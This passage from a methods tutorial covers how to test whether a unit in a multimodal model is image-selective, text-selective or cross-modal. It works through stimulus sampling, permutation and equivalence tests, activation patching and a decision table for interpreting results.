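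The test should avoid asking whether the picture and caption match, because the answer is "yes" for VV and TT and "no" for the other two conditions. A unit that helps to produce "yes" would therefore have the same pattern as a unit that responds to any match. In the navigation study, some neurons had the maximum interaction index because they were active for only one of the animal's two choices.

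With 20 pictures and 20 captions for each of violin, trumpet and neutral, there are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairs. Testing each pair in two orders with each of three questions takes 21,600 runs, and each run can record every unit in the model.

### Treating the stimuli as a sample

Pairs that share a photograph or a caption aren't independent, so the calculation has to treat the photographs and captions as the sample, not the pairs.

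Neuroscientists often treat related observations as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of a leading journal for this mistake and found it in 12% of papers. He suspected it in another 36%.

Treating the stimuli as a sample, rather than as fixed, can change the results a lot. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) showed this with brain scans of 111 people who had viewed 20 faces and three shapes. The standard analysis treated the people as a sample but the pictures as fixed. In that analysis, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes, with a z-score of 26, and more to angry faces than to fearful ones, with a z-score of 3.3. Treating the pictures as a sample too reduced the scores to 2.8 and 0.7. Across 100 brain regions, the number that distinguished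 faces from shapes at a threshold of z = 3 fell from 59 to 2. Scanning more people wouldn't have solved the problem, because the number of stimuli limits how much a study can detect.

For the violin unit, the researcher averages the activation for each photograph over all the violin and trumpet captions. This gives 20 values for violin photographs and 20 for trumpet photographs. Suppose the image effect is 7 and the values for each instrument have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is then 2 × √(2/20) = 0.63, and the 95% confidence interval is about 5.7 to 8.3.

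This calculation allows for a different choice of photographs but not of captions. Averaging by caption has the opposite problem. Westfall and colleagues warn that doing the two analyses separately doesn't keep the false-positive rate at its stated level. A mixed-effects model is the better solution, since it estimates the variation between photographs and between captions together.

A permutation test is another option. *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* describes one for single neurons in monkeys, which compares the real effect with the effects after 1,000 random shuffles of the neuron's firing rates. The p-value is

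p = (number of shuffles with a larger effect + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

To test the violin unit's image effect, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole photographs, keeping each photograph's activations for all its captions together. This test needs more than a few photographs. With five of each instrument, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, and no effect, however large, could pass a threshold of 0.001.

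### Finding the unit and testing it

A researcher usually finds an interesting unit by searching through many. Even if none of 10,000 units responds to either instrument, a significance threshold of 0.001 will select about 10 by chance for each of the three tests: image effect, text effect and interaction.

Testing these units again on the same stimuli would be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) recommends using separate data for selection and testing, which here means new photographs and captions.

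Suppose 60 units pass the image test in the search, including about 10 false positives. Dividing 0.05 by 60 gives a threshold of about 0.0008 for the second test, so we expect about 10 × 0.0008, or 0.008, false positives to pass both tests. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles can't reach this threshold because its smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. The second test needs at least 1,199 shuffles.

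The search should also include mismatched pairs, because matching pairs alone would miss two kinds of unit. VV − TT is zero for a unit that responds to any match, and for a unit with an image effect of 4 and a text effect of −4, like the opposite neurons in monkeys.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several comparisons besides a network with random weights, including random rotations of a layer's activations. If the rotated units are image-only as often as the original units, the layer's individual units have no special role in representing the picture.

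### Showing that an effect is negligible

To call a unit image-only, the researcher has to show that the caption makes no meaningful difference. A significant image effect and a non-significant text effect aren't enough because, as Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a non-significant result may mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. These two results also don't show that the image effect is larger than the text effect. Testing that requires a direct comparison, which in this design is VT − TV.

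*Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero. But an equivalence test, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) presents for psychologists, can show that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, which sets a bound on each side of zero, and then usually runs two one-sided tests, one against each bound. The effect passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

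For the violin unit, a reasonable bound might be 0.7, a tenth of the image effect in the search. The researcher should choose it before looking at the new data. Suppose the text effect is 0.1 and the standard deviation between captions for the same instrument is 1. The number of captions then determines the conclusion:

| Captions per instrument | Standard error | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
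|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | −1.08 to 1.28 | Undecided |
| 20 | 0.32 | −0.43 to 0.63 | Negligible |

The text effect isn't significantly different from zero in either row, but only the larger experiment supports calling it negligible.

An effect can also be both statistically significant and negligible, as *That's just like, your opinion, man* notes in a study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer. With 200 captions per instrument, a text effect of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 0.5. The interval excludes zero, so the effect would be significant, but it would still be too small to matter by the chosen standard.

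The average text effect can be small even when the unit responds strongly to the caption. Suppose VV is 8, VT is 5, TV is 1 and TT is 4. The violin caption raises the activation by 3 with a violin picture and lowers it by 3 with a trumpet picture, so the average text effect is zero. The researcher should therefore test VV − VT and TV − TT separately, and call the unit image-only only if both differences are within the bounds.

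### Swapping activations between runs

To test whether the unit affects the model's answer, the researcher can swap its activation between runs, as in the example of the church and the bridge. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this swap. Inserting the activation from an altered input into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Inserting the original activation into the altered run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer.

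Suppose the model is asked which instrument the picture shows, and the image-only unit has the same activations as before. Inserting its value from the TV run into the VV run lowers its activation from 8 to 1. If the model then becomes less likely to answer "violin", the part of the unit's activity that depends on the picture contributes to the answer. To check the procedure, we can also insert the value from the VT run, which should change nothing because the activation is 8 in both runs.

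The results apply only to the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", which finds the parts of a model that process the landmark but not those that recognize the sentence as English. Likewise, swapping between VV and TV won't find units that respond to musical instruments in general.

A swap can also show how information about the picture reaches the unit. The researcher copies the image-token activations at one layer below the unit from the TV run into the VV run. If the unit's activation falls to 1, the information was still in the image tokens at that layer. If it stays at 8, attention had probably already moved the information to later tokens, such as those of the caption.

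A swap with no effect on the answer is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. A unit that normally adds 2 to the logit for "violin" would then seem to add only 0.6. If backup components replaced the full 2, the unit would seem to have no role.

Inserting the original value into an altered run can reveal some of these units. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of swap to sort the connections inside language models. In an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs, so altering any one breaks the result, but restoring just one doesn't repair it. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, so altering one changes nothing, but restoring one repairs the result. In an ADDER gate, both kinds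 of swap have an effect. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths with the same function.

The agreement-only, either-input and additive units are the same three cases, with the picture and the caption as inputs. Changing the picture in VV from a violin to a trumpet lowers the activation by VV − TV. Changing the picture in TT from a trumpet to a violin raises the activation by VT − TT.

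| Unit | VV − TV | VT − TT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-only (AND) | 7 | 0 | +7 |
| Either-input (OR) | 0 | 7 | −7 |
| Additive (ADDER) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

The difference between the two changes is the interaction, since (VV − TV) − (VT − TT) = VV − VT − TV + TT. Calculating this difference is better than checking whether each change passes a threshold. If the threshold were 3 for one change and 4 for the other, the additive unit would look like an AND gate. Chen and colleagues warn of the same error when the two kinds of swap aren't equally sensitive.

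### From the results to a conclusion

In the decision table, a higher activation for the violin or a positive interaction counts as "positive" if it is significant and larger than the bound. A result is "negligible" if its confidence interval is within the bounds. A positive interaction supports a cross-modal conclusion only if the results are the same for both orders and all three questions. The same condition applies to the other rows, except the last two.

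| Image effect | Text effect | Interaction | Further check | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negligible | Negligible | VV − VT and TV − TT are both negligible | Modality-selective, responds to the image |
| Negligible | Positive | Negligible | VV − TV and VT − TT are both negligible | Modality-selective, responds to the text |
| Positive | Positive | Negligible | VN and NV are both higher than NN | Cross-modal, adds the two inputs |
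| Positive | Positive | Positive | VN and NV are about the same as NN | Cross-modal, needs a violin in both |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | VN and NV are about as high as VV | Cross-modal, but a trumpet suppresses the response |
| Positive | Positive | Negative | VN and NV are about as high as VV, and NN is low | Cross-modal, a violin in either is enough |
| Positive | Negative | Any | Neutral conditions show which instrument raises the activation in each channel | Responds to both channels but prefers different instruments |
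| Negligible | Negligible | Positive | Matching pairs of other instruments also activate it | Responds to any match |
| Changes with the question or order | Changes with the question or order | Any | Letter answers and the model's mistakes | May follow the answer, the requested source or the latest input |
| Any interval crosses a bound | Any interval crosses a bound | Any interval crosses a bound | More photographs or captions | Undecided |
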